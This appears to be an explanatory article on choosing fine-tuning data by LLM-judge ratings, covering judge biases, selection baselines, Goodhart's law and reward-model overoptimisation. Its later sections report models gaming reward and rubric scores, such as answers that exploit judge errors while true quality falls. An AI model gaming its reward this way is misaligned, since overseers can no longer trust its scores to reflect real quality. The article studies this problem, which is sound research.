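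Changing the judge's prompt takes fewer resources. In Soumik's tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. None of his methods consistently reduced the preference for padding. His strongest combination had the judge reason step by step, score five criteria, and repeat the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. It raised Llama's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 65% to 69.5%, but lowered its accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5% on a benchmark where the worse answer has superficial appeal. Accuracy fell partly because the method declares a tie when the verdict changes with the order, which discards some correct verdicts.

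Repeating the same request and averaging the scores doesn't remove bias. Sunkavalli found that it made judges' essay scores more consistent, but not more accurate. If a judge adds half a point for bullet points every time, the average of ten scores still includes that half point.

Developers usually check a correction by measuring whether the judge agrees with people more often, but that can mislead too. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor using only surface features could match 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Some of those features probably accompany real quality, since better models may also format their answers better. Even so, a judge could agree with people fairly often while making little use of the answers' content.

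## Do models trained on the top-rated examples turn out better?

To test a rating, researchers train two copies of the same model on equal numbers of examples from the same pool. One copy gets the top-rated examples, and the other, the random baseline, gets randomly chosen ones. If both do equally well, the money spent on ratings didn't improve the model. Training a third copy on the longest answers is also useful, because judges often favour length and measuring it takes almost no effort.

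### Deita's controlled test

Liu and colleagues ran all three in 2023. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on 6,000 examples at a time and scored the resulting models on MT-Bench. Their strong pool was the 306,000 examples they later used for Deita. Their weak pool had 100,000 examples from Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and FLAN. They expected the weak pool to be more repetitive, lower in quality and closer to what developers usually have.

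| Selection rule | Strong pool | Weak pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Highest quality scores | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| Highest complexity scores | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Highest quality scores in a sample of 50,000 | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Highest ChatGPT accuracy ratings in a sample of 50,000 | 5.61 | 4.44 |

On the weak pool, choosing by quality score beat random selection by 0.74 points, and choosing the longest answers beat it by 0.72. The two rules may have picked different examples, so this doesn't prove that the scorer only measured length. Still, a developer with this pool would have gained only 0.02 points by using the scores instead of choosing the longest answers. On the strong pool, choosing the longest answers beat random selection by only 0.10, compared with 0.35 for choosing by quality score.

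The quality scorer also needed a large pool to choose from. With only 50,000 examples from the strong pool, it did no better than random selection. Selecting 6,000 examples keeps the top 12% of that sample but the top 2% of the full pool, so the score may have been useful only at the very top of its range.

Selecting examples by ChatGPT's accuracy ratings, the method used in *AlpaGasus*, did worse than random selection on both pools. One possible reason is that short, simple answers have few places to go wrong, so a judge looking only for errors may rate them highly. Liu and colleagues report a single score for each setting, so small differences in the table could be noise.

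Complexity scores, which rate only the instruction, produced gains similar to those from quality scores. The full Deita method, which combines both scores and skips near-duplicates, reached 6.46 on the strong pool.

### Grading a model by the criteria that chose its data

These gains are hard to interpret because the judge that grades the model uses nearly the same criteria as the judge that rated the training data. If both judges add half a point for extra detail, whether or not the user needs it, selection will favor detailed answers. The model then learns to write that way, and its MT-Bench answers earn the same half point.

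A random baseline doesn't remove this problem. The baseline model learns from less detailed answers, so it doesn't get the judge's bonus for detail, and the difference in scores looks like an improvement in quality. Switching from MT-Bench to AlpacaEval doesn't solve it either, since another GPT-4 judge may also score detailed answers higher.

The gains may be real despite the overlap. If the criteria identify good answers, a model trained on those answers should improve, and the judge's scores should rise. But distinguishing real improvement from a shared bias requires independent evidence.

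Liu and colleagues had four human annotators compare answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. The annotators could call one answer significantly better or say that neither was. The Deita model won 34% of comparisons against the random baseline, tied 43% and lost 23%.

This result is encouraging but weak evidence. If each prompt produced one verdict, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in five. People can also favour longer answers. The Deita model used the full method, so the result doesn't show how much the quality scores contributed.

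### Tests with checkable answers

Liu and colleagues also compared the models on four tests with known answers, so the scores don't depend on a judge's taste. The tests were MMLU; ARC, which has school science questions; HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage; and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table shows how many points the Deita models gained or lost compared with models trained on 10,000 random examples. The LLaMA 13B and Llama 2 13B models were trained on 10,000 selected examples, and the Mistral 7B model on 6,000.

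| Test | LLaMA 13B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | +3.7 | −2.7 | +2.4 |
| HellaSwag | +2.1 | −1.6 | +1.1 |
| MMLU | +13.3 | +0.1 | +3.2 |
| TruthfulQA | −2.4 | +9.7 | +6.2 |
| Average | +4.1 | +1.4 | +3.2 |

The average score rose for all three models, but only Mistral improved on every test. For Llama 2, the whole gain came from TruthfulQA, and its average on the other three tests fell.

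LLaMA's gain depends mostly on an MMLU score of 60.60, which looks suspicious and could be a mistake. The other fine-tuned LLaMA models in the comparison scored between 47 and 53, and the newer Llama 2 reached only 55.33 after training on the same number of Deita examples. Without MMLU, LLaMA's average gain is about 1.1 points.

Llama 2's MT-Bench score rose from 5.78 to 6.79, a large gain, but its MMLU score hardly changed, which shows that the two kinds of test can give very different results. Zheng and colleagues' small training set had a similar effect. The evidence from Mistral is stronger, because it improved on all four tests as well as on MT-Bench.

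### Is choosing the longest answers enough?

The 2024 paper *Long Is More for Alignment* focused on the longest-answer baseline, training models on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers in Alpaca or a version of the WizardLM data. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 rated these models above ones trained on the *AlpaGasus* selection or on LIMA's 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The models also remained competitive on tests of knowledge.

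The objection to Deita's MT-Bench scores also applies to the judges' preference, since a judge biased towards long answers will favour a model trained to write them. But the comparison still counts against quality ratings, because a developer has little reason to pay for a rating if it can't beat a word count even on a test that suits it.

Length isn't always a safe substitute, though. In Yang and colleagues' low-rated pool, choosing the longest answers worked better than random selection for Llama but worse than random for Mistral. Long answers in a low-rated pool may still be bad.

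### Larger pools

Many deployed models are trained on far more than 6,000 examples. In 2024, *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* used two datasets of about a million examples each to test methods that score examples with the model's own signals instead of an outside judge. Almost none clearly beat random selection.

In their 2025 paper *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison and colleagues tested methods for choosing up to 2.5 million examples from pools of up to 5.8 million. Many methods did worse than random selection, and some got worse with a larger pool. The most reliable method chose examples whose internal representations in a language model resembled those of the target tasks. This suggests that relevance to the task may be a better guide than general quality.

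Scale may explain part of the result. A developer who keeps almost half the pool will keep many of the same examples under any rule, so even an accurate rating makes less difference.

### Coverage as a rival to quality

A random draw also has the advantage that it tends to represent the whole pool, while top-rated examples may come mostly from a few kinds of task. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested whether this difference in coverage explains why random selection does so well.

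One study compared random selection with five scores of difficulty, such as the perplexity of the answer and how much the model's confidence varied during training. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of three datasets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Random selection often matched or beat the difficulty scores. The study didn't test ratings for helpfulness or depth, so its results apply to those only if selecting by them also concentrates on certain kinds of example.

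To measure coverage, they had the model turn each example into an embedding and grouped similar examples. They then compared *P*, the share of the pool in each group, with *Q*, the share of the selected subset in each group:

divergence = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Suppose half of a pool is about cooking and half about programming. A subset with the same split has a divergence of 0, while a subset containing only programming has a divergence of about 0.31. With base-2 logarithms, the maximum is 1, reached when the two distributions have no groups in common.

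Subsets with lower divergence, and therefore better coverage, produced more accurate models, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. However, these correlations were calculated across subsets of different sizes. A tiny subset tends to represent the pool less well and also gives the model less to learn from, so part of the correlation may come from size. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that coverage causes the improvement.

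They then selected for coverage directly. To choose 500 examples, for instance, their method divides the pool into 500 groups and takes one at random from each. On the three question datasets, this worked about as well as random selection. They expected this result because a random draw already represents a narrow dataset well.

They also tried 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, which mixes many kinds of task. The table shows results for OLMo 2 7B on MMLU, BBH (a set of difficult reasoning problems) and HumanEval (which runs the model's Python code against tests).

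| Share of data used | MMLU: random | MMLU: coverage | BBH: random | BBH: coverage | HumanEval: random | HumanEval: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.9 | 61.6 | 47.4 | 48.6 | 30.8 | 30.5 |
| 5% | 61.2 | 62.6 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 36.5 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 61.6 | 62.7 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| 15% | 61.9 | 62.1 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| 25% | 61.7 | 62.6 | 48.2 | 48.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |
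| 100% | 62.2 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

Selecting for coverage beat random selection in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. The advantage on MMLU is consistent but small, never more than 1.4 points. The HumanEval results vary too much to support a firm conclusion. For example, the random baseline fell by more than five points when the data doubled from 5% to 10%.

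Choosing examples by difficulty could fail badly with very little data. With 1% of the examples, two of the difficulty scores led to BBH results of only 7.5 and 11.5, compared with 47.4 for random selection. Pandia and colleagues tried taking the hardest example from each group instead of a random one, but this didn't help.

Discarding most of a mixed dataset can also hurt coding performance. In the HumanEval column, even the best result with a quarter of the data was 5.7 points below training on all of it. *AlpaGasus* reports that its model also did relatively poorly at coding, and suggests that its filter may be responsible because it removed a larger share of coding examples than of examples in general. A cut-off applied to the whole pool can unintentionally shrink one skill's share of the data.

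Deita's near-duplicate filter protects coverage only to a limited extent. Liu and colleagues tested it separately on examples whose combined quality and complexity scores were near average. Compared with choosing at random from those examples, the filter raised the MT-Bench score from 5.82 to 6.17 on the strong pool and from 4.34 to 4.68 on the weak one. Avoiding near-duplicates helped as much as choosing by quality on the strong pool, but only about half as much on the weak pool.

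### Do the scores predict a dataset's training value?

Researchers can also test a quality score by training a model on each of many datasets and checking whether the high-scoring datasets produce the best models. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, did this with more than 120 datasets, three base models and 22 benchmarks.

Answer length was the strongest positive signal. Its rank correlation with performance was 0.81 in maths and 0.40 overall, but −0.29 in code. Ratings of how correct and complete the answers were also tended to rise with performance, but ratings of how clear the instructions were did not, and their correlation with maths results was −0.51.

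It would be a mistake to read the 0.81 as advice to pick the longest maths answers in a pool, for several reasons.

The correlation is across whole datasets, which also differ in topic, size, age and the model that wrote the answers. Suppose one dataset has full solutions to competition problems and another has brief answers to school exercises. The first may produce the better model, but choosing the longest answers from the second won't turn them into full solutions.

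Many of the long answers are reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem step by step. Answers in OpenThoughts3, one of the successful datasets, average more than 14,000 tokens. The benefit may come from the worked steps rather than the length. An extra paragraph praising a book, like those in the Evol Quality rewrites, wouldn't provide the same benefit.

The training settings differed too. *OpenDataArena* aims to make the dataset the only variable, but it uses separate settings for long reasoning data. For Qwen2.5 7B, the learning rate is ten times higher for this data than for other data, and the maximum example length is 32,768 tokens instead of 4,096. Some of the apparent effect of length could therefore come from these settings.

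Some datasets also contained test questions. The project found problems from Omni-MATH and LiveCodeBench, two of its own benchmarks, in two training datasets, and warned that other datasets built from these would include the same questions. A model trained on such data could score well by memorizing answers.

The negative result for code is useful despite these problems because it shows the relationship doesn't hold for every skill. A scorer that rewards length the same way in essays and programs will probably choose badly for one of them.

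A dataset's value also depends on the model being trained, which a score based only on the text can't take into account. The project ranked 23 datasets by the results they gave with Qwen2.5, and again with the newer Qwen3. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.90 for maths, but only 0.28 for code and −0.32 for general tasks. One dataset ranked first for general tasks with Qwen2.5 and twentieth with Qwen3. With so few datasets, −0.32 could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the best general-task datasets for the older model were also best for the newer one.

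### Testing Deita and QuRating directly

In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the Deita quality scorer and 17 other measures, including QuRating, which scores texts separately for writing style, required expertise, facts and trivia, and educational value. For each of six fields, they took 8 to 14 public datasets and trained three base models on each dataset. They then compared each dataset's average score with the trained models' results.

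The table shows the size of the correlation, averaged over the three base models, but not its direction, so a large number can mean that higher scores went with worse results. The last row is Liang and colleagues' own measure, which compares a dataset's embeddings with those of a reference dataset from the same field. Higher scores mean a closer match.

| Measure | General | Maths | Science | Medicine | Finance | Law |
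|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deita quality | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| QuRating: writing style | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| QuRating: expertise | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| QuRating: facts and trivia | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| QuRating: educational value | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Match with reference dataset | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

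The Deita scorer was unreliable. In law, its correlations with the three models' results had magnitudes of 0.46, 0.59 and 0.24, but they averaged only 0.04 because their signs differed. The same happened in science and finance. A developer who relied on the score could have chosen better data for one base model and worse data for another.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. With eight datasets, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with 14 it must exceed about 0.53. None of the Deita scorer's 18 correlations, one for each combination of field and base model, is large enough.

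QuRating's expertise score looks better, especially in maths and science, but Liang and colleagues deliberately mixed datasets from the relevant field with unrelated ones. Because the score measures required expertise, it might do well in maths just by ranking maths datasets above general chat, without distinguishing good maths data from bad. They also say the score "collapses" in medicine, so its correlation of 0.65 there may well be in the wrong direction.

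The mix of datasets also favours the measure that Liang and colleagues designed, because it works by recognising the right field. The medical pool has one medical dataset and seven others, so a single result could account for much of the 0.77 correlation. Liang and colleagues attribute the measure's poor results in finance and law to the same imbalance, but it evidently didn't prevent a high correlation in medicine.

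The Deita scorer could still be useful within a single pool. Liu and colleagues built it to rank individual examples, and its scores might help identify refusals or garbled answers in a law dataset or a chat dataset, even if they can't show which dataset is more useful. But the benchmark shows that a high average score is a poor reason to choose one dataset over another.

### When is selection worth the cost?

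Selection is most likely to help when the pool contains many bad answers. In Deita's test, selecting by quality improved results about twice as much on the weak pool as on the strong one. *AlpaGasus*-style ratings didn't help even on the weak pool, so selection also depends on good ratings.

A different kind of score shows a similar pattern. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* doesn't rate answers for quality. For each example, it finds the most similar other example in the dataset and shows it to the model as a demonstration:

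score = loss with the demonstration − loss without it

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the answer. A high score means the demonstration made the prediction worse, which the researchers take as a sign that the model is weak at this kind of task and could learn from the example. The table compares Llama 2 7B trained on the top-scoring 1% of two datasets with the same model trained on all the data. The test average covers the same four tests as the Deita comparison.

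| Training data | AlpacaEval | Test average |
|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca (52,002 examples) | 27.75 | 55.25 |
| Top 1% of Alpaca (520) | 39.50 | 56.17 |
| All of WizardLM (63,655) | 59.25 | 55.02 |
| Top 1% of WizardLM (636) | 60.12 | 55.45 |

Selection raised the AlpacaEval score by almost 12 points on Alpaca, where many answers are short and weak, but by less than one point on the WizardLM data. Gains on tests with checkable answers were small for both datasets. The comparisons are with training on the full dataset, not on a random 1%, so they don't show how much of the gain came from choosing examples by rating and how much from training on fewer poor examples.

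The benefit can also depend on the model. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Mistral did better when trained on only the high-rated examples than on all the data, but Llama did slightly worse.

The other good reason to select examples is that a developer may be able to train on only a few thousand. A rating can then at least keep out some bad ones. Liu and colleagues found that training on 3,000 examples selected with Deita gave about the same MT-Bench score as training on the whole strong pool. Adding more selected examples raised the score at first, then lowered it.

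But a small, select dataset can limit what a model learns. In *OpenDataArena*, tiny datasets such as LIMA and LIMO gave a lot of improvement per example, but models trained on them often scored lower than models trained on larger datasets. LIMO, a set of 817 mathematical reasoning examples, even lowered Llama 3.1 8B's maths results. The best maths dataset for both Qwen models had 558,000 examples.

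The evidence gives little reason to rank every example by helpfulness or depth if a developer has a clean pool and enough computing power to train on most of it. The money is probably better spent removing broken answers and near-duplicates, then checking that each important skill is still well represented. A developer who does buy ratings should compare a model trained on the top-rated examples with one trained on a random sample of the same size, partly using tasks with checkable answers.

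## Why can a higher score mean lower quality?

In several of the tests above, models trained on top-rated examples did no better than models trained on random ones, and a few did worse. An imperfect score always gives smaller gains than a perfect one would, and a short calculation shows how much smaller. But an imperfect score isn't enough to make quality fall, so a drop must have an additional cause.

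### What selection achieves

Measure score and quality in standard deviations from the pool average, and suppose they are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, and average quality rises with the score along a straight line whose slope is their correlation, *r*:

average quality at score *s* = *r* × *s*

If a developer keeps only the top scorers, then:

rise in mean quality = *r* × mean score of the examples kept

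The mean score of the kept examples depends only on the share of the pool that the developer keeps. It equals the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, divided by that share. Deita kept 6,000 of 300,000 examples, or 2%. For the top 2%, the cut-off is 2.05 standard deviations above the pool's mean, the curve's height there is 0.0484, and the mean score is 0.0484 / 0.02 = 2.42.

If the correlation between score and quality is 0.5, the average quality of the chosen examples is 1.21 standard deviations above the pool average, half the gain that a perfectly accurate score would give. About one in twelve of the chosen examples is still worse than the pool average.

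The same formula applies to anything else that correlates with the score. If answer length correlates with the score at 0.7, average length rises by 1.69 standard deviations, which is more than quality rises. This would happen even if length and quality were unrelated in the pool.

| Share kept | Mean score | Rise in quality (*r* = 0.5) | Rise in length (*r* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% (60,000 examples) | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
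| Top 2% (6,000 examples) | 2.42 | 1.21 | 1.69 |

Keeping a tenth as many examples adds only 0.51 to the gain in quality. Under these assumptions, a stricter cut-off always increases the gain as long as the correlation is positive. The trained model may still get worse if the smaller set loses coverage.

The score also exaggerates the gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat the score as true quality plus independent noise. If both are normal, the real share of an apparent gain is:

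variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

A correlation of 0.5 between score and quality means the noise has three times the variance of quality, so only a quarter of the apparent gain is real. An answer that scores 4 points above average is probably about 1 point better than average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

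### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- **Regressional:** the proxy is only partly correlated with the goal, as in the calculation above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
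- **Causal:** a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Informed writers may give longer answers, but padding an answer doesn't make its writer better informed.
- **Extremal:** the relationship holds for ordinary cases but breaks down at the extremes.
- **Adversarial:** someone, or some system, deliberately manipulates the proxy.

If the noise is normally distributed, the regressional kind only makes gains smaller, but with other noise it can make quality fall. The causal kind wastes effort on a feature that doesn't help, which does no harm unless the feature itself is harmful. The other two kinds can also make quality fall.

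### A feature that helps up to a point

Detail is a good example of a feature that can break down at the extremes. A few more sentences often improve a short answer, but twenty more paragraphs rarely do. Let *x* be an answer's length in standard deviations above the pool average, and suppose that:

quality = *x* − 0.4*x*²

Quality is highest at *x* = 1.25 and then falls. If the judge's score simply follows length, selection has these effects:

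| Share kept | Mean length | Quality compared with a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% (60,000 examples) | 1.40 | +0.93 |
| Top 2% (6,000 examples) | 2.42 | +0.43 |
| Top 0.1% (300 examples) | 3.37 | −0.79 |

Keeping the top 2% of answers by this score gives less than half the benefit of keeping the top 20%, and keeping the top 0.1% is worse than choosing at random. A developer could easily miss the problem, because the score's correlation with quality across the pool is 0.87, which is high by ordinary standards, and a random sample would contain few answers long enough to reveal it.

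### Errors that take over at the top

A very high score can come from very high quality or from a very large error in the score. The stricter the cut-off, the more it matters which of these is more likely.

Suppose a glitch gives the maximum score to 300 of the 300,000 examples, whatever their quality. If the developer keeps 6,000 examples, quality rises by 1.16 instead of 1.21. If the developer keeps only 300, all of them have glitched scores, and quality doesn't rise, whereas without the glitch it would have risen by 1.68. A check of 1,000 random examples would include only one affected example on average.

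Heavy-tailed errors work in a similar way. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of incomes, produces extreme values much more often than a bell curve, such as that of heights. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) again treats the score as quality plus error, and assumes the two are independent. It proves that if the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the mean quality of the examples above the cut-off returns to the pool average as the cut-off rises. If the errors have a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, mean quality instead grows without limit.

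*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports a negative correlation between score and goal among the top scorers. This is compatible with the previous result, because quality can rise with score at first and then fall back towards the average. Among the very highest scores, a higher score then means lower quality.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study the case where quality has an upper limit. If scoring errors are normally distributed, selection keeps improving quality towards that limit. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail, the gains level off. With heavy-tailed errors, quality falls back to the average.

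They also show that selecting answers by score can do worse than choosing at random even when the judge's errors are normally distributed, if the errors are largest for bad answers. Suppose half the answers in a pool are good. The judge's scores for good answers average 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for bad answers average 0, with a standard deviation of 3, because it gives some bad answers very high scores.

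| Answers kept | Share of pool | Good answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 50% |
| Scores above 1 | 43% | 58% |
| Scores above 3 | 9% | 13% |

The judge gives good answers higher scores on average, so a loose cut-off improves the selected data. But the answers that pass a strict cut-off are mostly bad ones that the judge scored too highly.

### Do these failures happen with real scores?

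Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The clearest evidence against them came from Starling 7B, whose scores for text written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. So heavy-tailed errors don't seem to be the usual problem, though the researchers could test only a tiny fraction of possible texts. They suspect that errors depend on quality, as in the example with two kinds of answer.

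Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct at least as often as answers in the whole pool. The six exceptions were all in Python programming. With the reward model InternLM2-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random.

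This is reassuring for most tasks, but it covers correctness, not depth or creativity, and a pool of 32 is too small to show what happens in the top 2% of a pool of 300,000.

The closest test on training data concerns web text for pretraining. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) used a classifier to score pages by their resemblance to a collection of better text. He built training sets by discarding between 41% and 93% of documents, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set. Average accuracy on 13 tasks first rose with stricter filtering and then fell. Every training set was 40 gigabytes, so a shortage of text can't explain the fall.

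Gao attributes the fall to regressional Goodhart, but with normally distributed noise, that effect should only have made the gains smaller. In his follow-up, the share of text resembling books stayed roughly constant until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. This suggests a better explanation, which is that the classifier was removing good text that didn't match the kind it favored, leaving data that covered a narrower range.

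Newer work also supports lighter filtering, at least for developers with plenty of computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a pool of 670 million tokens of web text with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1%. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered pool eventually gave the best results. A model with 15 million parameters did better with filtered text, and so did larger models early in training. The unfiltered pool contained more text to learn from, which explains part of its advantage, so the result doesn't show that the filters chose badly.

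*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) adds that classifier filters help largely by removing bad text, not just by finding text that resembles the best. If ratings of fine-tuning data work the same way, removing only the lowest-rated examples would give much of the benefit while relying less on the accuracy of the highest ratings.

### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 how quality changes as a model's answers are pushed further towards a high score. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they had a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, and then raised the proxy's score in two ways:

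- **Best-of-*n* sampling:** the model writes *n* answers, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This changes nothing in the model itself.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the proxy's scores serve as the reward in training.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-*n*: gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(α − β log *d*)

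Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the new answers and the original model's, and measures how far the answers have moved. The constant α reflects the early gain, and β reflects how quickly that gain wears off. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-*n* peaks at 1.00 when *n* is about 147. It falls to 0.95 at *n* = 1,000 and 0.66 at *n* = 60,000, so a developer who generated 60,000 answers would get a worse result from about 400 times as many answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

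Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores and a smaller decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, worked no better than stopping training early.

These results come from one gold model and older GPT-3 models. The gold model can also be wrong about what people want, and the curves don't include that error.

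### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The researchers used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline, so the models were exploiting more than length.

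Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how the best achievable gain depends on *M*, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and on *K*, the KL divergence the developer allows:

gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

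More optimisation therefore helps only until *K* reaches roughly log *M*, because beyond that the proxy doesn't contain enough information to guide further improvement. Adding comparisons also helps slowly. On the fitted curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000.

This extends the result of Gao and colleagues, who varied the number of comparisons but found no simple rule. The exact shape is less certain, because a plain log *M* curve fits almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues approximated the effect of reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring answers from a large sample, rather than training any models with it.

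Other researchers question how often the decline occurs. Khalaf and colleagues argue that as *n* grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Gui and colleagues reach a more cautious result, that true quality can change direction at most as many times as average quality does when plotted against the score's ranking. If quality dips, recovers and dips again among the top scorers, a developer who stops increasing *n* at the first decline could stop too soon.

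In Gui and colleagues' tests, only one of the 65 combinations clearly improved and then got worse, while several others got worse from the start. On two sets of maths problems with 256 answers each, none of four reward models showed a clear decline when given the question and answer in the normal way. The decline is a real risk, but it isn't the normal result with current reward models and a moderate number of candidates.

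### Why rewriting and reinforcement learning carry more risk

Selecting from a fixed pool limits how much the data can change. Keeping the top-scoring share *p* gives a KL divergence from the pool of log(1/*p*), which is about 3.9 for the top 2%, while the best-of-*n* tests in 2022 reached about 10. More importantly, selection can only keep answers that already exist. If the longest has 2,000 words, using a judge that favours length can't produce one with 5,000. Most of the answers were also written without regard to the scorer, so features that exploit its mistakes appear in them only by accident.

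Fixed-pool selection can still go badly wrong, as the programming results show. But the developer can read the chosen examples before training on them.

Rewriting produces new answers, so over the rounds of a method like Evol Quality, answers can become more padded than any in the original pool. However, ChatGPT isn't given the scores while it rewrites, and it stops after five rounds. It can't learn that praising a book earns an extra point and add more praise to get it. That safeguard would be lost if a developer had it keep rewriting until the score rose.

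In reinforcement learning, a model that happens to exploit a scoring mistake can keep exploiting it more, even when the mistake is very simple. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Such an answer would be rare in a fixed pool, but reinforcement learning with this rubric would not discourage it. In the tests by Wang and colleagues with a deliberately biased judge, the biased score kept rising in six of eight settings while the score without the bias stalled or fell.

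Reinforcement learning can also move much further from the original model than selection can. In best-of-*n*, doubling the number of answers adds at most about 0.7 to the KL divergence, so raising the divergence from 10 to 20 would require going from 60,000 answers per prompt to more than a billion. Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps would roughly quadruple it.

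In the 2022 tests, reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-*n* did, and its quality began to fall only at a greater divergence. A developer who stops near the peak may therefore get a better model than selection could provide. But the peak is hard to find, because the proxy's score keeps rising after quality has begun to fall.

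## What happens when a model is trained to maximise the criteria directly?

In 2026, several research groups trained models on rubric scores and then graded them with judges not used in the training. The rubric scores usually kept rising. Quality, as far as the outside judges could measure it, often stopped improving or fell, though not on every kind of task.

Most of this work uses a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one prompt, often 8 or 16, and a judge scores each against the prompt's rubric. GRPO then compares each score with the others:

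advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If one answer in a group includes advice on when to see a doctor and the others don't, the model becomes more likely to give that advice. If the judge wrongly thinks an answer includes the advice, training still makes that answer more likely.

### A weak judge and a strong one

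Mahmoud and colleagues trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. They trained on each set once with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and once with a strong one, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both judges with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both fields, while the weak one agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. The weak judge erred mostly by giving too much credit. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

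The researchers checked each model every 25 training steps. They looked at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had rejected at the previous check:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

If the judge gives 100 equally weighted new credits and all three panel members reject 65 of them, the rate is 65%. The measure is conservative because a credit that only two members reject doesn't count as rejected.

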